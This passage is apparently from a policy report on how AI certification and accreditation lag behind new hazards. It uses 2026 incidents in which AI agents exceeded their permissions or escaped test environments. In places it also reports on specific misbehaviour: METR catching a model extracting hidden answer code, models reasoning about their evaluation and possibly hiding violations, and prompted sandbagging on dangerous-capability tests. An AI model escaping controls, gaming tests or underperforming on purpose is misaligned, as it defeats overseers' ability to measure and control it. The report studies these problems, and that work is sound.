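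When the lag began is debatable. The EU's Code of Practice named loss of control a year before the Hugging Face breach, so in Europe the authority came first. Some incidents were also older than they seemed. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's cases came from evaluations dating back to April. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and an incident cannot prompt a new test until someone notices it. The end of the Hugging Face breach on 13 July is a convenient starting point because the incident became public within days.

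| Date | Response | Days after 13 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Hugging Face publishes its reconstruction | 14 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three cases | 17 |
| 4 August | AISI discloses its own incident | 22 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish investigations | 44 |
| 18 September | California's governor orders recommendations and faster work on auditing | 67 |
| 1 October | AISI announces that it can resume most evaluations | 80 |
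| 14 October | Singapore releases its kit for testing agents | 93 |
| 16 October | American agencies define a "control incident" | 95 |
| 12 November | Australia publishes guidance on test environments | 122 |
| 16 November | California's agencies publish recommendations | 126 |
| 1 May 2027 | California's criteria for auditors are due | 292 |

The organisations that ran the tests reacted first. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that a coming model had crossed the critical threshold for cyber risk in its safety framework. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* reports that by 26 August OpenAI had delayed research, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

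#### Defining the hazard

The American definition of a control incident came from a list of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. It can happen outside computer security, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. The agencies also define near misses, which should help because serious incidents are rare.

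The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a document. This makes sense because an agent that obeys an attacker may need different safeguards from one that exceeds its mandate unprompted. But a tester who sees an agent break a rule then has to find out whether an attacker caused it. Singapore's January kit tests for adversarial prompts, so an application could pass that test and still be prone to control incidents.

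One of the ten practices is already close to a test, so a scheme owner could add it to its criteria fairly quickly. Before restarting an agent after an incident, the operator should verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. However, passing this test would mainly show that the same incident is unlikely to happen again, and the next agent may get around the controls in a different way.

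Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), tells organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It covers environments for testing AI in cybersecurity, but not those where agents do their everyday work. If Larkfield let its chatbot book appointments in a hospital's computer system, the hospital would need different guidance.

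#### Building the test

A tester has to give the agent a realistic chance to misbehave without letting it hurt anyone. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute had given its agents internet access because an attacker would have it. That made the evaluation more realistic, but it also let agents act against real people. Before resuming its evaluations, the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time and reassessed their design. A laboratory could use a simulated internet instead, but a capable model may recognise it as a test.

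Another difficulty is that nobody can set a sensible number of runs until researchers know how often a behaviour occurs under the chosen conditions. AISI's agents exceeded their remit in about 8% of runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once (0.918³⁵ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic's three cases amount to one in 47,000 runs, and at that rate the tester would need about 141,000 runs. The two rates are not a fair comparison of the models, because the evaluators gave them different tasks and access.

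The scheme owner must also decide whether to test the agent or the environment around it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* surveys well-known security documents, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and RAND's work on protecting models from theft, and finds none that scores how well a particular environment contains an agent. The author runs Coder, a software vendor, and may gain from such a score, but his survey suggests that a certifier could not have just adopted an existing one in July. He found a more suitable scoring system, published in March 2026 and still under community review. It grades the strength of an environment's defences, which is little evidence of whether the agent will try to get past them.

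#### Looking for the test in schemes

Singapore's October kit comes closest because it covers whether an agent stayed within its permissions, which is the right thing to test in a deployed product. But IMDA had planned work on agents since January, so the 93 days in the table do not measure how quickly it can respond to an unexpected hazard. The kit is also only guidance and may not yet be part of any firm's accreditation.

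BSI launched its three schemes on the same day. Biometric Update's account of the schemes mentions no test of whether an agent stays inside its environment. If AIUC-1 has kept to its claimed quarterly schedule, it has had at least one new edition since July, but whether any edition added the test is unconfirmed.

The TÜV organisations clearly know about the hazard. On 13 October their association, TÜV-Verband, pointed out in *KI-Agenten* that agents had repeatedly escaped from their test environments, and called for mandatory independent tests of the most capable models before release. Its members sell testing, so they would benefit from such a mandate. The association also published a survey in which 78% of German companies saw a risk that agents would take unwanted actions. Six weeks later, it presented the new certification programme. The most demanding of the programme's three certificates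 includes tests of selected properties, such as how a system copes with unexpected inputs, but mobiFlip's description does not mention containment.

These organisations may have had little choice. The TÜV criteria were nearly finished when the incidents happened, and adding an unvalidated test could have delayed the programme or made its certificates less reliable. No scheme appears to have made a test for this hazard a condition of certification by the end of November 2026.

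A related NIST project, on how organisations should identify AI agents and limit their access, gives an idea of the pace to expect. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST published a concept paper in February 2026, received more than 600 responses, and issued ten principles on 27 October, with a practice guide to follow. Although NIST began this work before the July breach, it took more than eight months to get from the concept paper to the principles. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

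#### California's dates

California's executive order of 18 September shortened the timetable for laws Governor Newsom had signed nine days earlier. Asianet Newsable reports that the state must publish its criteria for auditors (IVOs) by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. The May deadline falls more than nine months after the breach. The state will use the criteria only to select auditors, and they need not include a test for escaping agents.

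The results will take longer. If the state designated its first IVO on 1 May 2027, that auditor's first annual report would appear in May 2028 at the earliest, almost 22 months after the breach.

The order also asked for advice on the hazard itself. One proposal was to add loss-of-control incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, to those that companies must report, according to Random Lengths News. The recommendations followed on 16 November, and the governor presented them two days later. They would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The summer's incidents happened during tests, when a certifier who looks only at finished products would not have been present. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15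 days, according to the news site CalMatters, which would shorten the earliest stage, though most of the delay comes later.

A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators can make an urgent bill take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house, and Wiblin notes that Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both. Even with an urgent law, someone would still have to write the tests.

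### The pace of the models

A one-year accreditation could easily outlast several leading models. In September 2026 the lead changed within about three weeks. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra joint first on 7 September, with 53 points each. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and a week later Artificial Analysis ranked it first with 58.

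Growth in what agents can do on their own is more informative about new hazards than a change at the top of a ranking, which does not necessarily bring one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the length of tasks that models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

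If one of these trends continued from the July breach until California's criteria are due in May 2027, task length would grow about fivefold at AISI's rate or almost tenfold at METR's. Over the three years that ISO usually needs for a standard, it would grow almost 400-fold even at AISI's slower rate. The 400-fold figure is not a forecast, given how uncertain METR's longest estimates already are, but it shows why a committee that chooses test tasks at the start of a project could not expect them to be suitably difficult at the end.

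Tests can become much easier for AI models well before then. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the benchmark, which humans can solve completely. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup. This increase took less than six months, while accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 took at least a year in the two cases above.

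Requirements can last longer than test tasks. "The agent shall stay within its permissions" will still apply to much more capable models, although testers will need harder environments to check it. A scheme that puts the requirement in its main document and lets laboratories update the tasks could avoid some of the delay. Someone would still need to check that the new tasks are good enough.

The timetable is a more serious problem for anyone who expects sudden change. Wiblin argues that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as summer 2027, and that rules to slow this down must be in place within three to nine months. This is a campaigner's estimate and could easily be wrong. If it is roughly right, certification will come too late to help unless the state can use existing tests.

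### Whether quick evaluations are enough

Governments and developers do not have to wait for certification. Anthropic disclosed its cases 17 days after the Hugging Face breach ended, and AISI reworked its evaluations in about two months. An evaluator working directly with a developer can write a test for one model and drop it once it stops being informative, without asking a committee. Quick evaluations may be more candid, too. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law.

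This could make slow certification tolerable for a while at the few frontier companies, which control the models and can stop a risky test the same day. But the capacity for such work is limited, and the incidents reduced it when governments needed it most. AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations stopped for roughly eight weeks.

A single fault can also affect evaluations for several developers. SC Media reports that Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, traced its customers' disclosures to one problem in one evaluation scenario. The commentary raises the question of whether an evaluator who discovers such a problem three months later could tell each customer which results were affected. ISO/IEC 17025 already requires accredited laboratories that find a defect in their equipment to examine its effect on earlier results. Accreditation could therefore improve quick evaluations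 now, even though the criteria for products lag behind current hazards. Many evaluators seem to want something like this, since more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

A quick evaluation also has no fixed consequence. A product that fails a certification test does not get its certificate, but a developer can often decide for itself how to respond to a worrying result from an outside evaluator. OpenAI voluntarily paused its largest run and chose when to restart it. That may have been a good decision, but outsiders had no agreed pass mark to judge it by.

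Quick evaluations help Larkfield's customers much less. AISI and METR concentrate on leading models and are unlikely to test an agent that books hospital appointments. Even a good result for the underlying model would not prove that Larkfield's agent stays within its limits. The hospital could instead require a test in its contract. SC Media's column on agent boundaries recommends checking what happens when a task is blocked, a tool fails or untrusted content tries to redirect the agent, and confirming that the surrounding controls stop a forbidden action. A competent security tester could run these checks on Larkfield's agent without waiting for a scheme to adopt them, but the hospital would have to know to ask for them.

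## Why established tests are easier to accredit

A hospital can write any test it likes into its contract with Larkfield, but an accredited laboratory must show that a test works before offering it under its accreditation. Much of the evidence already exists if many laboratories run the test. If the test is for a hazard discovered last summer, somebody has to produce the evidence from scratch, and some of it may be unobtainable for years.

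### What a laboratory has to show

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that follows a standard method as written only has to verify that it can perform the method properly. If it invents a method, modifies one or uses one outside its intended scope, it has to validate the method, according to *7.2.2 Validation of Methods*, an online guide to the standard. This means collecting objective evidence that the method suits a specific use. AgroParisTech, a French university for agriculture and food science, says a laboratory should ideally follow its own validation with a trial at several qualified laboratories.

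The guide lists several kinds of evidence, which a laboratory can combine. Four of them look very different for a test of lead in drinking water than for a test of whether an AI agent exceeds its permissions.

| Evidence | Lead in drinking water | An agent that exceeds its permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results on reference materials | Samples with a known amount of lead | No agent with a known rate of violations |
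| Stable results when conditions vary | Temperature, volume, equipment | Wording of the task, tools, time limit, the model's settings |
| Agreement with another validated method | Several older methods | None for a new hazard |
| Agreement between laboratories | Each laboratory measures part of the same sample | Each laboratory needs the same model version, environment and definition of a violation |

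Reference materials are probably the hardest to obtain. A chemist can dissolve a known amount of lead in water, but nobody knows how often a given agent will overstep its limits in use. Anthropic's three cases in more than 141,000 runs show that the hazard exists, but they are far too few to calibrate a test. Researchers could train an agent to misbehave at a chosen rate and check whether the test detects it, although the next real case might look quite different from the trained behavior.

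Results also have to stay consistent when conditions change slightly. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes in syntax. Two laboratories that phrase a request differently could therefore disagree about the same model.

ISO (2019) describes the usual experiment for measuring how much results vary within and between laboratories. Its basic method applies to procedures already standardised and in regular use in a number of laboratories. The same experiment can give a preliminary estimate for a new test, but only if several laboratories are willing to run the test before any scheme requires it. For water analysis, BSI publishes a standard on organising such a trial for a new method, including the number of laboratories and the schedule.

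AI evaluators had no comparable technical standards for severe hazards in August 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) described the practices of its members, the leading developers. Without such standards, results were hard to compare. To replicate a test, an outside assessor may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rules, which developers often find difficult to provide. Even then, the same model can respond differently to the same prompt.

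A laboratory's obligations continue after accreditation. ANSI's *Ensuring the Validity of Results in ISO/IEC 17025:2017* mentions repeat tests, quality-control materials and regular proficiency testing, in which laboratories compare their results on the same or similar items. If only one laboratory runs a test, it has no other laboratory's results to compare with its own.

Validating a new test takes time and money. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that evaluating one model on an existing set of tasks takes about 1,000 runs, plus human review of the suspicious ones. This usually takes at least a week or two. Validation would mean doing something similar for several models at several laboratories, and repeating the work whenever the test changed.

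Many established benchmarks have had little validation either. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) cites an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks. Only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and at most ten reported repeated evaluations or statistical significance. But a laboratory can fill these gaps with little work when the questions and answer key are fixed.

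A laboratory can choose to validate a test for an undemanding use. It could show within days that it consistently measures an agent's accuracy on 500 fixed questions, but it would need records of agents in hospitals to show that this accuracy predicts the agent's behaviour there. The laboratory could seek accreditation for either claim, though only the first is achievable soon, and a buyer may not notice which one it made.

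### How a reasonable rule selects the wrong test

Suppose the owner of Larkfield's scheme wants to test whether agents exceed their permissions when they book appointments. It could use one of three tests. In a quiz, the agent answers 500 multiple-choice questions about what it may do. In a scripted test, the agent attempts 100 booking tasks in a simulated hospital system, and software searches the logs for forbidden actions. In an open trial, security testers spend a week provoking the agent in a realistic copy of the system, then judge what it did.

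In this hypothetical example, reliability is the correlation between the scores two laboratories give the same agents. Relevance is the correlation between the test's scores and how well the agents stay within their permissions in real use.

| Test | Reliability | Cost per agent | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0.97 | $500 | 0.1 |
| Scripted test | 0.80 | $6,000 | 0.5 |
| Open trial | 0.60 | $40,000 | 0.7 |

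The owner accepts any test that has a reliability of at least 0.90 and costs no more than $10,000. Only the quiz qualifies, but it is the least relevant of the three tests because an agent can know the rules and still break them.

Supporters of the other tests could try to make them more reliable by running them several times and averaging the scores. If the disagreements between laboratories are random, *k* runs of a test with reliability *r* have a combined reliability of:

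*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The scripted test needs three runs to reach 0.90, and the open trial needs six. Those runs would cost $18,000 and $240,000 respectively, so both tests would fail on cost instead. Repeating the tests would not help if the laboratories disagreed about what counts as a violation, because each would repeat its own interpretation.

The owner has good reason to care about reliability because, in classical test theory, a test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.04 could therefore have a relevance of at most 0.2. High reliability removes this limit but doesn't make the quiz more relevant.

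A better rule would reject every test with a relevance below 0.4 and then choose the most reliable one within the budget. That would select the scripted test. But a real scheme owner would not have the relevance column. It can get a price from a quotation and estimate reliability from a few weeks of trials, but calculating relevance requires knowing how often agents misbehave in use. For a new hazard, it has to rely on expert judgement, which a committee will find easier to dispute than a measured number.

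### How an admitted test loses its meaning

Once a scheme has adopted a test, laboratories can keep producing consistent scores long after the test has stopped being informative. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. It contains 500 problems from open-source software projects, and a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, so it began with more quality control than most benchmarks.

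#### Faulty and leaked questions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description did not include.

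That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. A model at 80.9% would already be close to that limit, even though it seemed to have plenty of room for improvement.

The answers had also leaked. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recall the corrected line of code from a problem's ID alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. At the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the answers instead of better programming.

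OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation in July. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200, and human engineers identified 249. A model that solved every sound problem and no broken ones would score about 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed many broken ones. Some of the broken problems have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

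OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But its audits describe specific faults that others can check, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

Comparing results between laboratories would not have revealed the flaw. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes how the center checked its setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. An accreditation assessor would be pleased with that agreement, but both organisations were using the same faulty problems, so their scores could match perfectly and still misrepresent the model's ability.

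#### Tests that run out of difficult tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, depends on having enough tasks that the best models fail. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, the larger set was no longer enough, and on 8 May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

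None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, as METR had pointed out in March, so estimates for the best models depended heavily on the curve METR fitted to the results. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A laboratory could repeat METR's calculation and get the same number each time without reducing this uncertainty.

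Other test designers have had the same trouble. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models' time horizon on such tasks might pass seven minutes by 2028. In September, GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the tasks, so the paper could only place the model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour.

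METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

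METR learns more from tasks like this about whether AI could take over research, but they would be harder to accredit. METR had designed its earlier tasks so that software could score them. Another laboratory can run that software, but it can't easily reproduce the judgement of METR's staff. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. His aim is to show that AI is less capable than the charts suggest, but METR itself found that agents do much worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

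#### Models that cheat or recognise the test

The most awkward results come from models that exploit the test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon depends on how one scores these attempts:

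- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, METR's usual rule;
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If a standard specified one of the scoring rules, laboratories' results would agree much more closely, but the laboratories would still know little about how long a task the model can handle.

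METR also saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR warns that it might become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A certificate for agents that commit few violations in a test could likewise go to agents that have learned to hide them.

Developers can also lower a score deliberately. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. Repeating the test would not reveal the manipulation if the model underperformed every time.

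### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks. A recurring complaint is that benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure. Four widely used fairness benchmarks, for example, left terms such as "stereotype" unspecified. Another study compared clinical benchmarks with what medical staff said they needed from AI. Most did not meet those needs, and none covered the tasks that staff wanted most urgently. Larkfield could therefore choose a well-known medical benchmark that tests nothing ward staff need.

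The review also helps explain how a test becomes established. Researchers often publish a benchmark together with a new model, and if the model is popular, others cite the benchmark too. Researchers are then expected to report scores on it, even when a more specific test would suit their work better. A study of 3,765 benchmarks found that only a small minority became widely used. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that citation counts are not enough to show which benchmarks to trust. This counts against using 100 citations as a rough sign of acceptance, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested.

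The review shows the range of things that can go wrong with benchmarks but not how often they do. It started from a well-known critique, followed citations in both directions and kept only papers mainly about problems with benchmarks. Such papers would rarely have focused on a benchmark that worked well.

#### Safetywashing and later work

Ren and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and ETHICS (a test of moral judgement), correlate closely with models' general capabilities. They called it "safetywashing" when developers present such capability gains as progress on safety.

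A developer could pass certification simply by waiting for a better model. If Larkfield's chatbot scored 75% on such a benchmark and the scheme required 80%, switching to next year's model might be enough, even if Larkfield did nothing about safety. The benchmark still has some value, because a model that knows more medicine probably does give fewer dangerous answers, but the scheme also needs other tests for hazards that remain or grow as models improve.

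The Frontier Model Forum has since raised the same question about tests of dangerous capabilities. It recommends checking whether a biological-weapons test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, and whether hacking exercises measure skill at real attacks or at solving puzzles. A laboratory could meet every repeatability requirement without making either check, because neither requires running the test again.

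In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) examined METR's time horizon using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. He recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons so that readers can judge how well human time represents difficulty.

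*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post that nobody has formally reviewed, examines uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at eight hours might really be at three and a half or at 18. That is a bigger problem for certifiers than for forecasters, who mainly need the trend, because a certifier has to compare a model's horizon with a pass mark.

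### Accrediting competence instead of fixed tests

Accreditation bodies can already let laboratories change their methods faster by granting a flexible scope. A conventional scope lists particular methods, and a laboratory has to apply for an extension to add another. For a flexible scope, the accreditation body assesses whether the laboratory can develop and validate methods within a defined field. The laboratory can then add methods in that field without a new assessment each time, and the accreditation body examines a sample of them at later visits.

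A laboratory with a flexible scope for testing agents' permissions could have added a scenario based on the Hugging Face breach in August 2026, as soon as it had validated the scenario. It would not have had to wait for the accreditation body, but it would still have needed time to find cases and run trials. A flexible scope also allows changes only within its field, so a laboratory whose scope covers chatbots' answers could not use it to start testing how agents behave on a network.

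When a laboratory changes its test method, its results from March may not be comparable with its results from September, let alone with another laboratory's. It can partly solve this by running the old and new methods on the same agents for a while and working out how the scores correspond. That doubles the testing, and it doesn't work if the old test is saturated. If every agent scores 99% on the old test and between 40% and 90% on the new one, no formula can convert an old score into a new one.

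Regularly replacing questions has a similar drawback. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025), which summarises the review by Eriksson and colleagues, recommends dynamic benchmarks as a defence against leaks and gaming. Models cannot have memorised new questions, but the new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so a score of 80% on one edition may not be comparable to 80% on the next.

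A regime can also accredit testers' general competence and let them choose the tests. Singapore's AI TAP and CREST already do much of this. This approach suits new hazards well because a good tester can respond to something that happened last week. But it makes products much harder to compare. A hospital with reports on two chatbots from different testers could not tell whether the better report reflects a safer chatbot or a more lenient tester.

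An accreditation body could run proficiency tests by giving every tester the same agent with ten hidden faults and publishing how many each one found. A hospital still could not directly compare chatbot scores from different testers, but it would know which tester was more likely to have missed something. Someone would have to keep inventing new faults, or the testers would learn what to look for.

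Levy and Perl propose standardising the claim instead. An authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies, and a statistical method would give an upper limit on the system's failure rate. They borrow the idea from aviation, where a critical function may be allowed no more than one failure in a billion hours. Certificates for quite different products would then be comparable. But their method does not cover deliberate attacks, and they demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, whose inputs are much easier to define than those an agent might meet on the internet.

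How much comparability a regime should give up depends on who will use the result. A hospital choosing between two chatbots needs a common test, while a regulator deciding whether one model is safe to release mostly needs to know about that model. Larkfield's scheme could serve both by using the scripted test for comparisons and the open trial to look for new problems, and reporting the results separately. In the example, this would cost $46,000 per agent instead of $500 for the quiz, and Larkfield would have little reason to do it voluntarily.

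## How money, liability and competition affect the criteria

The technical obstacles to new tests would matter less if someone involved gained from overcoming them. Developers, auditors, officials and courts all have reasons to prefer existing tests, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Developers put their effort into what the test measures

A developer wants to know early what tests its product will have to pass. If a test is fixed, engineers can run it themselves, repair what fails and plan a launch date. A new test that appears a month before launch could delay even a safe product. But a company that knows exactly what an assessor will measure can also neglect everything else. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the minimum standard may become a ceiling because companies aim only for compliance.

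The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in a 1991 paper on people who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. A much simplified version of the paper's model fits Larkfield.

Suppose Larkfield's safety staff spend *x* days a week on the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, which the certificate's test measures, and *y* days on keeping it within its permissions, which the test ignores. A day on either task is worth $3,000 to Larkfield, because it leads to fewer complaints. The certificate adds *w* thousand dollars for each day spent on answers, through better scores and more sales. The same people do both jobs, so extra work on one makes extra work on the other more expensive. In thousands of dollars, Larkfield chooses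 *x* and *y* to maximise:

3*x* + 3*y* + *wx* − ½(*x*² + *y*² + *xy*)

At the best choice, a little more work on either task costs as much as it brings in. This gives *x* = 2 + 4*w*/3 and *y* = 2 − 2*w*/3, as long as *w* is no more than 3. The last column assumes that a day of work on permissions prevents three times as much harm to patients as a day of work on answers.

| Extra reward for a day on answers | Days on answers | Days on permissions | Harm prevented (units) |
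|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| $1,500 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| $3,000 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

As the reward grows, Larkfield increases its safety work from four days a week to six, but its patients end up less safe. This result depends on the assumptions. If a day on either task prevented the same amount of harm, the total harm prevented would rise from 4 to 6, and the certificate would do some good despite ignoring permissions. If separate teams did the two jobs without competing for staff or money (so that the *xy* term disappears), Larkfield would spend three days on permissions however large the reward.

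Holmström and Milgrom argued for weakening the reward for a measured task when an unmeasured one matters a lot. A scheme owner could do this by publishing a detailed report instead of awarding a badge for a high score. They also suggested giving the two kinds of task to different people, so a scheme could require a company to have staff who look only for hazards outside the test.

For AI certificates, this is still a prediction. The closest evidence Papakonstantinou and colleagues offer is about user satisfaction. Chatbots that tell people what they want to hear score better on satisfaction but become less reliable. This shows that a rewarded measure can rise while the quality people care about falls, but it doesn't show how much effort a certificate would divert.

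The same paper suggests why companies rarely do more than the test requires. Buyers will not pay more for a safer product if they cannot tell it from a well-advertised one, a problem economists call a "market for lemons" after George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. In the survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but far fewer felt able to assess those practices. Investors who value safety but cannot assess it will probably rely on a familiar certificate.

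### Auditors need their clients to invite them back

An auditor has to recover the cost of each test it develops. If a new test costs $200,000 to build and validate, and the auditor uses it in 20 audits, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each. If the hazard changes after four audits and the test is no longer useful, it adds $50,000. Competitors may also copy a new test without paying to develop it. Reusable methods are therefore more profitable, which gives even honest auditors a reason to prefer them.

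There is some direct evidence that evaluators feel pressure to keep clients. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. According to Jefferson Public Radio, evaluators told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member behind AB 1405, that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

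AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks goes further, claiming that numerous safety groups privately agreed with a statement attacking Anthropic but felt unable to sign it without risking relationships or future funding (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Hendrycks signed the statement himself and did not name the groups in the quoted post, so his claim is weaker evidence than Saurous's testimony about his own profession.

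These accounts show that some evaluators feel pressure, but not that any evaluator dropped a test or softened a finding because of it. They suggest that the pressure comes partly from the need for access and not only from fees, since an evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs permission to examine an unreleased model. Such an evaluator might well propose a test that the developer has already run instead of one that requires new access.

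### Officials need criteria they can defend

An official who rejects an auditor may have to justify the decision to the applicant, a legislator or a judge. That is easier with a recognised standard, because other people have already worked out the reasons for it, whereas an official who adopts a new test has to supply them. The official is also to blame if the new test fails a safe product, but if an old test misses a hazard, the official can at least point out that everyone else was using it too. SB 813's instruction to align with existing standards fits this account, but legislators could also have wanted consistency for its own sake.

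In a letter dated 25 August, the Business Software Alliance (2026) criticised the bill's state system for designating IVOs as premature because the legislature had not decided which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit should examine. Methods still differ with the type of system, the risk and the setting. The alliance argued that by designating auditors now, the state may favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field has had time to find better ones.

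It also objected that the bill requires too little of applicants. They do not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised framework or independent validation of their methods. Customers and courts may still trust a firm because the state has designated it.

The worry about locking in early methods is plausible, but it is still a prediction because the state has yet to choose its criteria. The alliance's remedy would make the problem worse in one respect, because requiring independent validation would keep out most tests for hazards that appeared last summer, along with some bad tests. The alliance also wants California to rely on international standards bodies, which are slow, though the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI has published more than 20 standards. That count gives little indication of which hazards the standards cover.

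The alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which could face these audits, and the accounting firm EY. The alliance would prefer companies to run their own risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Like ISO/IEC 42001, these let each company choose which hazards to consider.

### Whether a lawsuit would favour the old test

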